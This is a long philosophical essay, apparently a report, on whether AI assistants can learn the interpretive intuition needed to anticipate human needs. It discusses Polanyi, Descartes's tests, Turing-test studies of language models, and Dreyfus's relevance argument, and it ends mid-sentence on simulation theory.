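# Can Machines Learn the Intuition Needed to Anticipate Human Needs?

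## What it takes to anticipate a need

Anticipating a need means acting on it, or offering to meet it, before the person states it. Nurses, hosts, secretaries and domestic servants all do this, and those who do it well usually struggle to explain how. Whether a machine could learn the same skill is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one about whether the ability to judge other people well is something a machine could acquire.

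In Robert Altman's film *Gosford Park* (2001), set in an English country house in 1932, the housekeeper Mrs Wilson says that what separates a good servant from the others is "the gift of anticipation". She has food ready when her employers get hungry and a bed ready when they get tired: "I know it before they know it themselves." In *Artificial intelligence as the perfect servant*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan wondered whether digital assistants might one day offer this kind of service, once they could draw on years of a customer's buying and viewing history. He was mildly surprised and a little frustrated that the online supermarket Ocado had still not identified him as a vegetarian after many years of orders. His order history presumably contained the evidence, so anticipating a need evidently requires drawing the right conclusion from the data and acting on it, as well as having the data.

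### One message and what it might call for

Suppose a traveller writes to her assistant, "My flight now lands at 11:40 pm." She is staying with a friend and has a meeting early the next morning. She may need a car, because the trains will have stopped. She may need someone to warn her host, who would otherwise wait up, or to push back the meeting. Or she may need nothing, because she sorted everything out before she wrote. The assistant's job is the same whether it is a person or a program.

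*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, divides proactive help into inferring what the user intends, timing the intervention and selecting what to offer. This division is sensible for a designer, but a slightly finer one is more useful for the wider debate because the philosophical objections tend to apply to only some parts of the skill.

The assistant first has to notice something. The most informative word in the traveller's message is "now", which marks a change of plan. An assistant that records the arrival time but misses the change has no basis for anticipating a need. Noticing a change also depends on knowing what normally happens. Krajewski (2013), in *The Power of Small Gestures*, a study of service at court, counts "not only following orders but anticipating them" as part of a servant's work, and lists local knowledge among the things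 that make service effective. Krajewski quotes a nineteenth-century German account of a valet who looks at the clock at a certain hour and coughs to rouse a porter who has nearly forgotten to send for the coach. The valet can use the clock this way only because he knows what the household does at that hour.

Anticipating a need also requires judging which facts are relevant. Countless facts have some connection with a late flight, such as the price of the ticket, the host's dog, and the closing time of the airport pharmacy. Nearly all of them make no difference to what the passenger needs, but one or two might matter a great deal. The pharmacy's closing time matters if she has run out of her medicine. Finding the facts that matter without checking them all is the relevance problem, which philosophers also call the frame problem in its broad sense. People solve it so easily in ordinary life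 that they rarely notice it.

The assistant must also work out why she wrote. The same words could be a request for help, an explanation of why she won't answer email tonight, or a complaint. Telling which she meant takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Her beliefs matter as much as her wishes. She may not have mentioned a car because a colleague is picking her up, in which case the assistant doesn't need to raise the subject. But if she wrongly thinks the trains run all night, the assistant should tell her they don't.

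### Need, preference and request

A request is what a person has asked for, a preference is what she would choose, and a need is what would actually serve her. The traveller has requested nothing. If asked, she might well prefer to keep the early meeting because moving it looks unprofessional. Moving it could still serve her better if the meeting is important and she performs badly on five hours' sleep.

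The distinction between needs and preferences is easy to lose. Mrs Wilson talks about hunger and tiredness, which are clear examples of needs, but when Carrigan applies her speech to digital assistants, he talks about anticipating people's preferences. Purchase histories encourage this shift because they record what people chose, and working out whether those choices did them any good takes a further step.

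Anthropic makes similar distinctions in its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", to the final goals behind them, and to "background desiderata", the implicit standards that a user might not mention even when spelling out those goals. For example, a user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it finds but not necessarily fix them. The document also asks the model to consider the user's long-term wellbeing and respect her right to decide matters within her own life. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always meet these aims.

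The bug example suggests that the assistant should tell the traveller that the last train will have gone, but leave her meeting where it is unless she asks to move it. That seems right, but balancing her needs against her preferences is still difficult. An assistant would be paternalistic if it put its own estimate of her needs above her preferences, but if it considers only her preferences, it will sometimes fail to warn her of trouble ahead.

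### Whether to act, and when

Even a correct reading of the need does not settle what to do. *Proactive Computing* (2026) treats prediction as only part of the task: a system that forecasts a user's next location or health risk, but does not decide whether or how to act on the forecast, remains incomplete. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fairly strict test of what counts as a proactive intervention:

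- The system introduces something that the user's instructions did not already entail.
- It could have stayed silent, simply completed the task, or done something else.
- It chooses on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the situation and the likely consequences.
- It aims at a benefit that the user endorses or shares.

A timer fails this test, even though it starts the interaction, because the user set the trigger in advance. Booking a car for the traveller would likewise not be anticipation if she had left a standing instruction to book one whenever she lands after eleven.

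Silence has to be a real option because interruptions cost something. *PASK* (2026), which describes a proactive assistant with long-term memory, turns the trade-off into a quantity for the system to maximise. Written out moment by moment, it is:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[(H_0 - \lambda I_0) + \gamma\,(H_1 - \lambda I_1) + \gamma^2 (H_2 - \lambda I_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The subscripts number the moments, and E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes. H measures how well the help meets the unstated need, and I measures the intrusion caused by help that is unnecessary, badly timed or irrelevant. The weight λ sets how much intrusion counts, and γ makes later moments count for less.

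In a one-step version of the traveller's case, the assistant estimates a probability p that she needs a car. Offering one gains b if she needs it and loses c if she does not, so the assistant should offer when pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c). A one-line offer is easy to ignore. If a needless offer does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the assistant should make it whenever p is above one in eleven. If mistakenly booking a non-refundable car does as much harm as a correct booking does good, the assistant should book only when p is above one half. An estimate between these two thresholds justifies offering a car but not booking one.

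Good servants found options in between. In the account that Krajewski quotes, a lady-in-waiting is too deep in thought to tell a footman where she is going. He closes the carriage door and delicately clears his throat, reminding her of the decision without making it for her. A machine can also prepare without speaking. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes ProAct, a system that uses the idle time between a user's messages to predict what she will want to know next and gather material on it. It then delivers the material at once, queues it for later, or stores it silently. A traveler's assistant could look up night taxis at six in the evening and hold the answer until she lands.

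Help can suit a person's aims and still come at the wrong moment, as a small study in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) shows. Sixteen people worked with an assistant called SpotMe. Fifteen gave it high ratings, between 5 and 7 points, for fitting what they were trying to do, and 13 did so for intervening at appropriate moments. But one participant felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe responded to a half-formed thought, while another wanted it to think a further step ahead.

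### Knowing more than one can tell

A human assistant who thinks of the host straight away may be unable to explain how the thought came to them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, built a theory of knowledge around cases like this. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully put into words.

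Polanyi's best-known example is recognising a face. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he writes that we can recognise someone we know among a million people, yet we usually cannot tell how we do it. *Tacit Knowing* (1962) shows how much detail is involved. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, and the composite still served only as one clue among others.

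Polanyi's explanation is that we attend *from* the details *to* the whole. We rely on the details of a face (which he calls the proximal term) while attending to the face itself (the distal term). Someone who feels the way with a stick in the dark at first notices the stick jerking against the palm. With practice, the person stops noticing the jerks and feels the stick's far end touching things. Turning attention back to the details tends to spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on individual fingers and seizes up. This would explain why asking experts for their method often yields so little, because they are not attending to the details they rely on.

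Polanyi observes that we also read moods in a face with only a vague idea of the signs we go by, and that the face is a clue to "the mind at work in it". Reading a mood this way is close to seeing that a guest is tired. From here on, interpretive intuition refers to a quick judgment of what a person means, wants or needs, made without steps that the person judging can report. It is one way of exercising theory of mind, which can also proceed by slow, explicit reasoning. The definition does not imply that such intuition is infallible or mysterious. Polanyi made a similarly modest claim about intuition in science, calling it a "work-a-day skill" for guessing, with a chance of guessing right.

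Polanyi argues that pupils acquire knowledge nobody can state by finding the pattern for themselves in cases their teachers show them. Medical students struggle for weeks to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and they finally discover something their teachers could not tell them. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify which syllables they were.

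Even when skilled people cannot tell how they do something, Polanyi accepts that outside observers can sometimes work it out. He gives a formula for balancing on a bicycle: steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Knowing this formula doesn't help a learner, and Polanyi concludes that such knowledge is useless unless the rider has it tacitly. That is surely right for human riders, but a machine might be able to steer by the formula itself, so the limits on what people can use in explicit form may not apply to machines.

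Polanyi's account is a problem for building an anticipating machine by having experts state their rules and programmers write them down. It is much less clear that it rules out a machine that learns from examples, as the medical students do. (The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to communities and can be acquired only by living in them, which is a harder obstacle.) Today's widely used AI assistants learn from enormous numbers of examples.

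### How a language model learns, and two questions about it

Most of these assistants run on a large language model. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), developers start with a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives stretches of text, often from a collection of trillions of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). After "To be or not to", it should learn to give "be" a high probability. An algorithm adjusts the weights after each attempt to reduce the error. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to make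 helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, including letting models use more computing power while they produce an answer.

We have to test an LLM to find out what it can do for the traveller. This description doesn't show that an LLM only predicts words, even though it was trained to predict them. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does, and it ignores the second stage of training.

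Tests can show whether a machine looks after the traveller as well as a perceptive person would. They give less direct evidence of whether it understands her as that person does, with some grasp of what it is to arrive tired in a strange city at midnight. People often confuse these two questions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It could answer the traveller perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that it understood her. LLMs work differently, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, but Block's example shows that even flawless performance would leave open whether a machine understands.

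Cognitive scientists distinguish performance on a task from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner stress that success on a task is evidence of competence, but that further evidence can overturn it. If an assistant offers a car when the flight lands at "11:40 pm" but offers nothing when it lands at "twenty to midnight", the earlier success probably depended on the wording. Failures can mislead too, because an assistant with no access to the calendar will never suggest moving the meeting, however perceptive it is. A fair comparison with a perceptive person therefore has to vary the cases and give both the same information.

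The rest of this report is mainly about whether machines can perform in this demanding sense. It also discusses understanding where an argument depends on it. This includes several arguments that a machine with no understanding of people must eventually fail them in practice.

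## Descartes's argument that no machine could converse

The best-known early argument that a machine without understanding must fail in practice comes from Descartes. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he described two tests that would always expose a machine built to look and act like a human being. Descartes thought machines could do a great deal. In the same part of the book, he treats the human body as a machine "made by the hands of God" and explains the heartbeat, digestion, memory and much of our movement without referring to the soul. He also thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape. The two tests mark the limit of what he believed could be explained mechanically.

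### The language test and the action test

Descartes accepts that a machine could speak. He imagines one that asks what you want when touched in one place and cries out that you are hurting it when touched in another. The question resembles an offer of service, but touch alone triggers it, so the machine would ask the same thing of someone who had brushed against it by accident.

Descartes argued that such a machine could never arrange its words in different ways to reply sensibly to whatever someone says in its presence, something even the least intelligent people can do. He did not think the obstacle was making the sounds, because magpies and parrots utter words without showing that they understand them, and people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood.

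The action test is broader. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, and the failures would show that they were not acting from knowledge. Descartes does not count excelling at a single task as evidence of a mind. A clock measures time more exactly than we can, and some animals outdo us at particular tasks but show no skill in others. If such skill were a sign of mind, he argues, those animals would have more reason than we do and would beat us at everything. He takes their uneven abilities as evidence that animals have no reason.

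He gives one explanation of why machines must fail, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, which Descartes calls its organs.
2. Each particular action needs its own arrangement.
3. Life presents so many different situations that no machine could contain an arrangement for every one.
4. So any machine will sooner or later meet a situation that it has no arrangement for, and will fail there.
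5. People cope because reason is a "universal instrument" that they can use on every occasion.

A rough count shows why the third step seemed sound. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible strings of ten words. If only one string in a billion makes sense, that still leaves 10²¹ messages to prepare for. The machine would need even more replies than messages, because the right reply to "My flight now lands at 11:40 pm" depends on who sent it and what she said before.

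Wheeler (2008) points out in *God's Machines* that Descartes's machine is more than a table of stored responses. In Descartes's physiology, vapours called animal spirits flow through tubes in the nerves and can reshape the brain around them, so the same stimulus can have a different effect next time. Such a machine can adapt and remember a little. Wheeler describes it as an integrated collection of special-purpose subsystems, each acting suitably only within its own domain. He also reads the language test as a special case of the action test, since Descartes explains the limits of machines without mentioning language. If Wheeler is right, a machine that talks well meets only part of Descartes's challenge.

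### What "morally impossible" means

The argument depends heavily on the third step, and Descartes does not claim to have proved it. He writes that it is "morally impossible" (*moralement impossible*) for a machine to contain enough different organs. The standard modern translation is "for all practical purposes impossible", and Wheeler follows the philosopher John Cottingham in accepting it. As evidence, Cottingham cites a passage in the *Principles of Philosophy* where Descartes explains moral certainty as the certainty we have about everyday matters that we never normally doubt, although we know that, strictly speaking, we could be wrong. The *Discourse* itself offers some support, because a few lines earlier Descartes supposes machines that imitate our actions as far as is "morally possible", where the practical meaning is the natural one.

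On this reading, Descartes made what Wheeler calls an empirical bet. He considered the machines he knew, judged that nobody could ever fit enough devices into one of them, and left it to science to find out where the limit lay. He then used the soul to explain what machines cannot do. According to Cottingham's *Immaterial soul and embodied human being*, Descartes believed in a non-material soul because he needed one to account for what physical science could not. *Cartesian dualism*, a Cambridge Companion chapter, contrasts Descartes's metaphysical arguments, which seem designed to rule out any chance that dualism is false, with his scientific discussions of the mind, which are much less dogmatic.

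Wheeler notes that Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris interpret the phrase differently. Parts of the text do support a less tentative reading of Descartes. He calls his tests "most certain", and later says that the rational soul could "by no means be educed from the power of matter". Someone who starts from that second statement could treat the tests as mere illustrations of what the metaphysics already guarantees, in which case no machine, however well built, could refute him. The empirical reading seems better, because Descartes would have had no need to argue about how many organs a machine can hold if he were simply deducing the limits of machines from the immaterial soul.

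### La Mettrie and Turing

Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, accepted Descartes's view that animals are machines and extended it to people. In *L'Homme machine* (*Man a Machine*, 1747), he argued that thought depends on the organisation of the body, and pointed to the effects of illness, opium and hunger on the mind. He suggested that a patient teacher might get an ape to speak with the methods that worked for deaf pupils. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player and duck, and La Mettrie wrote that a talking machine could no longer be considered impossible for "a new Prometheus".

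La Mettrie's argument is a serious reply to anyone who starts from the immaterial soul, but it is much weaker against Descartes's empirical prediction. La Mettrie imagined a talking machine as a mechanical flute player with more clockwork, and Descartes had claimed that no craftsman could ever supply enough clockwork to make a machine converse.

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with a fixed mechanism that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the tape carries a coded description of another computing machine, the mechanism follows the description and produces whatever that other machine would have produced. One can therefore make the machine do something new by writing new instructions, without changing the mechanism. Digital computers work on this principle, so the second step of Descartes's argument, that a machine needs a separate organ for each action, is false.

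Wheeler thinks this idea would have amazed and excited Descartes, who had no way of considering it. But Turing's machine is universal in a narrower sense than Descartes's reason. It can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out for it, whereas Descartes thought reason could cope even when nobody had spelled one out. Wheeler objects that a general-purpose reasoning machine faces the relevance problem. Turing came to favour educating a machine over programming everything into it.

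Learning also casts doubt on the third step. Descartes imagined devices that someone would have to build one at a time. Nobody designs an LLM's response to the traveller's message, because training adjusts the whole network on vast amounts of text. It is not obvious whether this produces a general ability or an enormous bundle of narrow ones. Millière and Buckner describe evidence for both from small networks. Researchers trained Othello-GPT on moves from the board game Othello, and later work suggested that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. That is fairly close to a Cartesian machine with a great many organs. Another network, trained on simple symbolic programs, first used shortcuts tied to particular content and later developed a general procedure for tracking variables.

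Even a bundle of specialised skills might be enough if it were large. Wheeler considers the possibility that human reason is itself such a bundle, which works in a wide range of situations but not in all of them. In that case Descartes held machines to a standard that people can't meet.

### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing proposed a test that leaves aside how a machine works. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, then has to say which is which. Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "can machines think?" According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he considered success sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and did not mean the game as a definition of it. The game resembles Descartes's language test, perhaps not by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's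 *The Turing Test* cites archival evidence, presented by Abramson, that Turing knew of Descartes's test when he wrote his paper.

Descartes wanted to know whether a machine could reply sensibly to whatever was said to it, while Turing's test requires the machine to seem human. A machine can fail Turing's test by replying too well, so that failure doesn't necessarily mean it would fail Descartes's test.

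Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen and, after at most five minutes, picked the one who seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

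The machine witnesses included two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games the researchers told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. In others they also told it to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they tested the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a version with 205 online participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

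The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A score of 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

| Machine | Instructions | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | – |
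| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Careless guessing cannot explain this, since it would have pushed the score towards 50%, and the same interrogators usually recognised ELIZA as a machine. GPT-5's 59% was only marginally above chance after statistical correction, but well above what a detectable machine would score.

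Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 met that forecast on the combined results, since interrogators picked the right witness in 64% of its games. It did not meet the stricter standard of being indistinguishable from a person.

Eight messages are a small sample of what someone might say. Few programs, if any, fit Descartes's description of a machine that talks when touched better than ELIZA, yet it won almost a quarter of the short games. Some interrogators chose it because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Longer conversations may help interrogators a little. Among online participants, LLaMa with the persona won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones, though these were different groups of people. Jones and Bergen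 suggest that the test might be harder to pass if it lasted an hour or more, or if the interrogators had expert knowledge.

How people played also affects what the scores mean. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation, and many could say only that one witness felt right. They were relying on interpretive intuition, which was usually wrong against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so ignorance was a fairly good sign that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a witness seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

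The low scores without a persona therefore do little to support Descartes's claim. A model that is identified as a machine because it shows too much knowledge or writes too neatly has still replied to what was said. Millière and Buckner write that LLMs "appear to challenge" his claim, and note that these models can converse fluently on virtually any topic. They are cautious about what follows, because a sceptic can say that the models do well only on cases that resemble their training examples. That is a reasonable worry about competence, but as a prediction about performance, Descartes's claim that no machine would ever produce suitable replies in open-ended conversation has turned out to be false.

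### Easy tasks, done every time

The action test has held up better. Descartes expected machines to excel at some things and fail at others that people find easy, which fairly describes recent AI. To measure these failures, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 simple questions to 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

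On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and weaker models' scores fell much further. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

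Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that makes 20 small judgments a day with 97% accuracy will get at least one wrong on almost half of all days. People judge a servant or a nurse partly on whether they can stop checking that person's work, so the consistent score is probably more useful to anyone who wants to rely on such a system.

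The exam does not show how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a human observer. It also consists of single questions about text and images, which are a much narrower test than acting in "all the occurrences of life".

The results also don't fit Descartes's explanation very well. He thought a machine would fail at tasks for which it had no organ. But given several attempts, each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family of questions, so they seem to have had the ability and used it unreliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. The failures look more like the result of weak visual perception and some unreliability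 than the absence of a universal instrument. People also misperceive things and make careless mistakes, although most could be expected to get these questions right.

### Replying and noticing

The traveller's assistant might answer her message with "Ugh, that's late! Hope you get some sleep on the plane." This apt, human-sounding reply would satisfy Descartes's language test and probably do well in Turing's game, but she would still be at the airport at midnight without a train.

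Conversation requires some of the skills involved in anticipation. If someone asks an assistant, "Do you know when the last train leaves?", a sensible reply gives the time, although the literal question is only whether the assistant knows it. Anyone who talks well has to work out what people mean from what they say and know a good deal about what they usually want. A machine that converses fluently has at least some of this ability and knowledge. Its success also removes the most general reason for thinking that machines cannot anticipate needs, which was that they could never cope with situations nobody had prepared them for.

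But in the imitation game the interrogator always writes first and the witness only has to respond, so the machine never has to decide whether to speak unprompted. It does not know the interrogator and cannot do anything for them except talk. Nobody checks whether the conversation helped the interrogator.

One part of the experiment comes close to testing anticipation. Without the persona, the models were given the goal of seeming human but had to work out what the interrogator would look for. They did this badly. GPT-4.5's score doubled once the researchers specified a suitable manner. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen commented that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". A person who has to tell an assistant exactly how to meet an unstated standard has lost most of the benefit of having one who anticipates.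 However, this is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4.5 is several generations old and Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-5 without the persona.

Krajewski's valet was not replying to anyone when he coughed to rouse the porter. Descartes's action test is closer to this case than his language test is, because it covers what a machine does when nobody has spoken to it.

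## The argument that only a being with needs can tell what matters

Many things were true of the household when Krajewski's valet coughed, and he picked out the one that called for action. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no digital computer could do this. In his view, some facts stand out as important only to a being with needs and concerns, and a computer has neither. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, provided its parts were enough like ours, so he was not defending an immaterial soul.

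### The jockey's mother

Dreyfus's main example is betting on horses, which he chose because it is more orderly than most of everyday life. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey, past results and competition. Dreyfus admits that a machine using only these facts might do better than the average bettor. But other facts could also affect the result, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just had a fight with the owner. Human bettors may not know such facts either, but Dreyfus claims that they can recognise the importance of one if they come across it.

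The philosopher Charles Taylor, who had taught a seminar on the manuscript, sent Dreyfus a sharper version in a letter. Suppose the mother of the jockey, Smith, died yesterday. A machine might well have stored the general fact that people often do less than their best just after a close relative dies. But whoever stored it would have had no reason to file it under betting, since it could matter just as much to an exam or a court case.

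Taylor considers how the machine might find it anyway. It could call up everything it has on jockeys, men and horses, but that would bring in all the facts about centaurs. It could test every fact about Smith for its effect on the race, but then it would have to examine the news that his second cousin has become dogcatcher in another city. The machine would never finish checking everything, so it would have to exclude whole classes of fact, and it would then sometimes miss what a person with the same information would see.

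Suppose the machine holds ten million facts, the larger of two figures that Dreyfus mentions for common knowledge, and can test a million items a second. It could check every fact individually in ten seconds. But to settle Taylor's case, it has to combine the facts that Smith is riding today, that his mother has died, and that bereaved people underperform. Ten million facts form about 1.7 × 10²⁰ sets of three, and testing them all at that speed would take more than five million years.

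A bettor who reads of a death in the obituaries sees at once that it matters to the race. Taylor explains that the bettor wants to pick the winner and understands a race as a risky effort that needs everything the jockey and horse can give. Because he knows what it is to strain to win, he can recognise or imagine any number of ways a jockey's effort might fail, without a stored list of them. Someone who has ridden horses will have a finer sense of this, but Taylor thinks even a "city-bred gangster" has some.

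### Rules for finding the relevant rules

An engineer might respond by giving the machine rules of thumb about relevance, but relevance depends on context. The weight of a chess piece never matters to a player choosing a move, but it may matter to a manufacturer of chess sets. So the machine must first recognise the context, which it can do only from features of the scene, and which features count depends on some wider context. At a social gathering, we know to take account of what people are wearing and ignore the number of insects in the room only because we already know what social gatherings are like. Dreyfus concludes that the programmer faces an endless regress of contexts. It could stop only at human life as a whole, which he thought nobody could write down as a set of facts.

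The same thing happens with rules. Wheeler points out that a machine with many rules of thumb for relevance requires further rules for determining which ones apply now, and then rules for choosing among those. He also borrows a puzzle from the philosophers Horgan and Tienson. If the machine retrieves an item before checking whether it is relevant, it has already done the search it was meant to avoid. Yet it is hard to see how it could check the relevance of an item it has not retrieved.

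Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It saves the battery by pulling out the wagon it sits on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not inferred that the bomb would come along. The next robot, R1D1, is designed to deduce the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant implications, when the bomb goes off.

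Computer scientists originally used "frame problem" for the narrower problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, they have more or less solved that problem. Fast search does not solve the broad one. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to think of combining those two words.

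### Concern before search

Dreyfus answers that our needs and concerns organise a situation before any search begins, so we meet things already as threats, openings or obstacles rather than as neutral facts. Taylor gives the example of a man among thugs who sees a bulge in someone's pocket as a menace. His fear for his life consists in seeing it that way. He does not first observe the bulge and then consult his wish to stay alive. Dreyfus thinks that even recognising a chair draws on a background of human activity, including the shape of our bodies and the fact that we get tired.

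Dreyfus thinks that giving the machine a list of weighted objectives, an obvious reply to this argument, would only give it more facts. The machine would use the list at set points to score options it already had, whereas a bettor's interest in winning affects which facts and options he notices. The objectives would also have to be specified in advance, while human concerns become only as specific as the situation demands, and Dreyfus thought some needs become definite only once something meets them. He cites the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, who argued that any two objects share as many properties as any other two. If so, we must treat some properties as more important than others even to judge that two things are alike.

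This is a powerful case against the programs Dreyfus was attacking. Exhaustive search takes too long, rules of relevance need further rules, and a list of goals comes into play too late. On Dreyfus's account, people get by without any of these because they have concern, which the machine lacks.

That last step is the weakest. Dennett compares philosophers who study thinking by introspection to people who watch a stage magician from the audience. They can say that the magician only appears to saw the lady in half, but that doesn't explain how he does it. Dennett's own example is making a midnight snack. He relies on knowing, among many other things, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, and he never notices himself using this knowledge. Something must make the right knowledge available at the right time, or his success would be luck or magic. Dennett therefore regards the relevance problem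 as everyone's problem and credits AI researchers with discovering it.

Dreyfus had already answered that there was no evidence of people unconsciously searching through stored facts. He may well have been right. But if the brain doesn't search a list, it must do something else that makes the obituary stand out, and "concern" is a name for the result. Until someone explains how concern produces that result, we can't be confident that a system without needs couldn't produce it too. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, makes a related complaint about Dreyfus's later work, which used the frame problem to argue that AI should give up internal representations.

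Wheeler describes a small example of a machine that responds to what is relevant without needing anything, a robot cricket built by Barbara Webb. Female crickets find a mate by following the male's song. In the robot, the ear nearer the sound responds more strongly and the robot moves that way, but the neurons that link hearing to movement respond only to the rhythm of the right song. Other sounds have no effect, so the robot never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones. The robot has no interest in mating, but Webb copied its selectivity from crickets, which do have that interest and evolved the selectivity. Wheeler says, however, that a machine made only of such devices runs into Descartes's objection that it could never hold enough of them.

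### From one's own needs to someone else's

Taylor's bettor is looking after his own money, but the traveller's assistant will not be the one stranded at the airport. So even if Dreyfus is right that concern reveals what matters, the assistant's own concerns would not be enough to show what matters to the traveller.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, thought that this step depends on a shared body and upbringing. In the 1960s he had proposed that programs could follow conversations by using a tree of contexts and subcontexts, and Dreyfus used that proposal to explain the regress. By the time he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum had become a critic of the field. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his view that people know some things "by virtue of having a human body". Some of this knowledge comes through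 touch and movement, so acquiring it requires at least a hand. He wrote that any symbolic version of it must lose "some information that is essential for some human purposes". He also thought that people learn some things only because other human beings have treated them as human.

Weizenbaum concluded that however intelligent computers become, theirs will always be an intelligence "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", a line reproduced by Today in Science History. His argument does not support so broad a conclusion. A description that loses information essential for some purposes may still be good enough for others. Reading about migraines won't tell anyone what a migraine feels like, but it is enough to know that the lights should be dimmer. Weizenbaum did accept that computers could be socialised in a very limited sense. His case depends on what exactly a machine would miss,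 but when he asked how human socialisation must differ, he called the answer obvious and, as the preface to *Human-like Computers* remarks, did not bother to give it.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman gave a more precise account of how one person's mind can be a guide to another's. Their view, called simulation theory, is that we can often predict people by using our own minds as a model. Many philosophers had assumed that we instead apply a theory, a body of general beliefs about what people in various states of mind tend to do. In Goldman's version, someone who wants to predict a friend pretends to have the friend's beliefs and desires, decides what to do given them, and attributes that decision to the friend without acting on it herself. Gordon put less weight on examining one's own states. In his version, she imagines facing the world from the friend's position and considers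 what to do.

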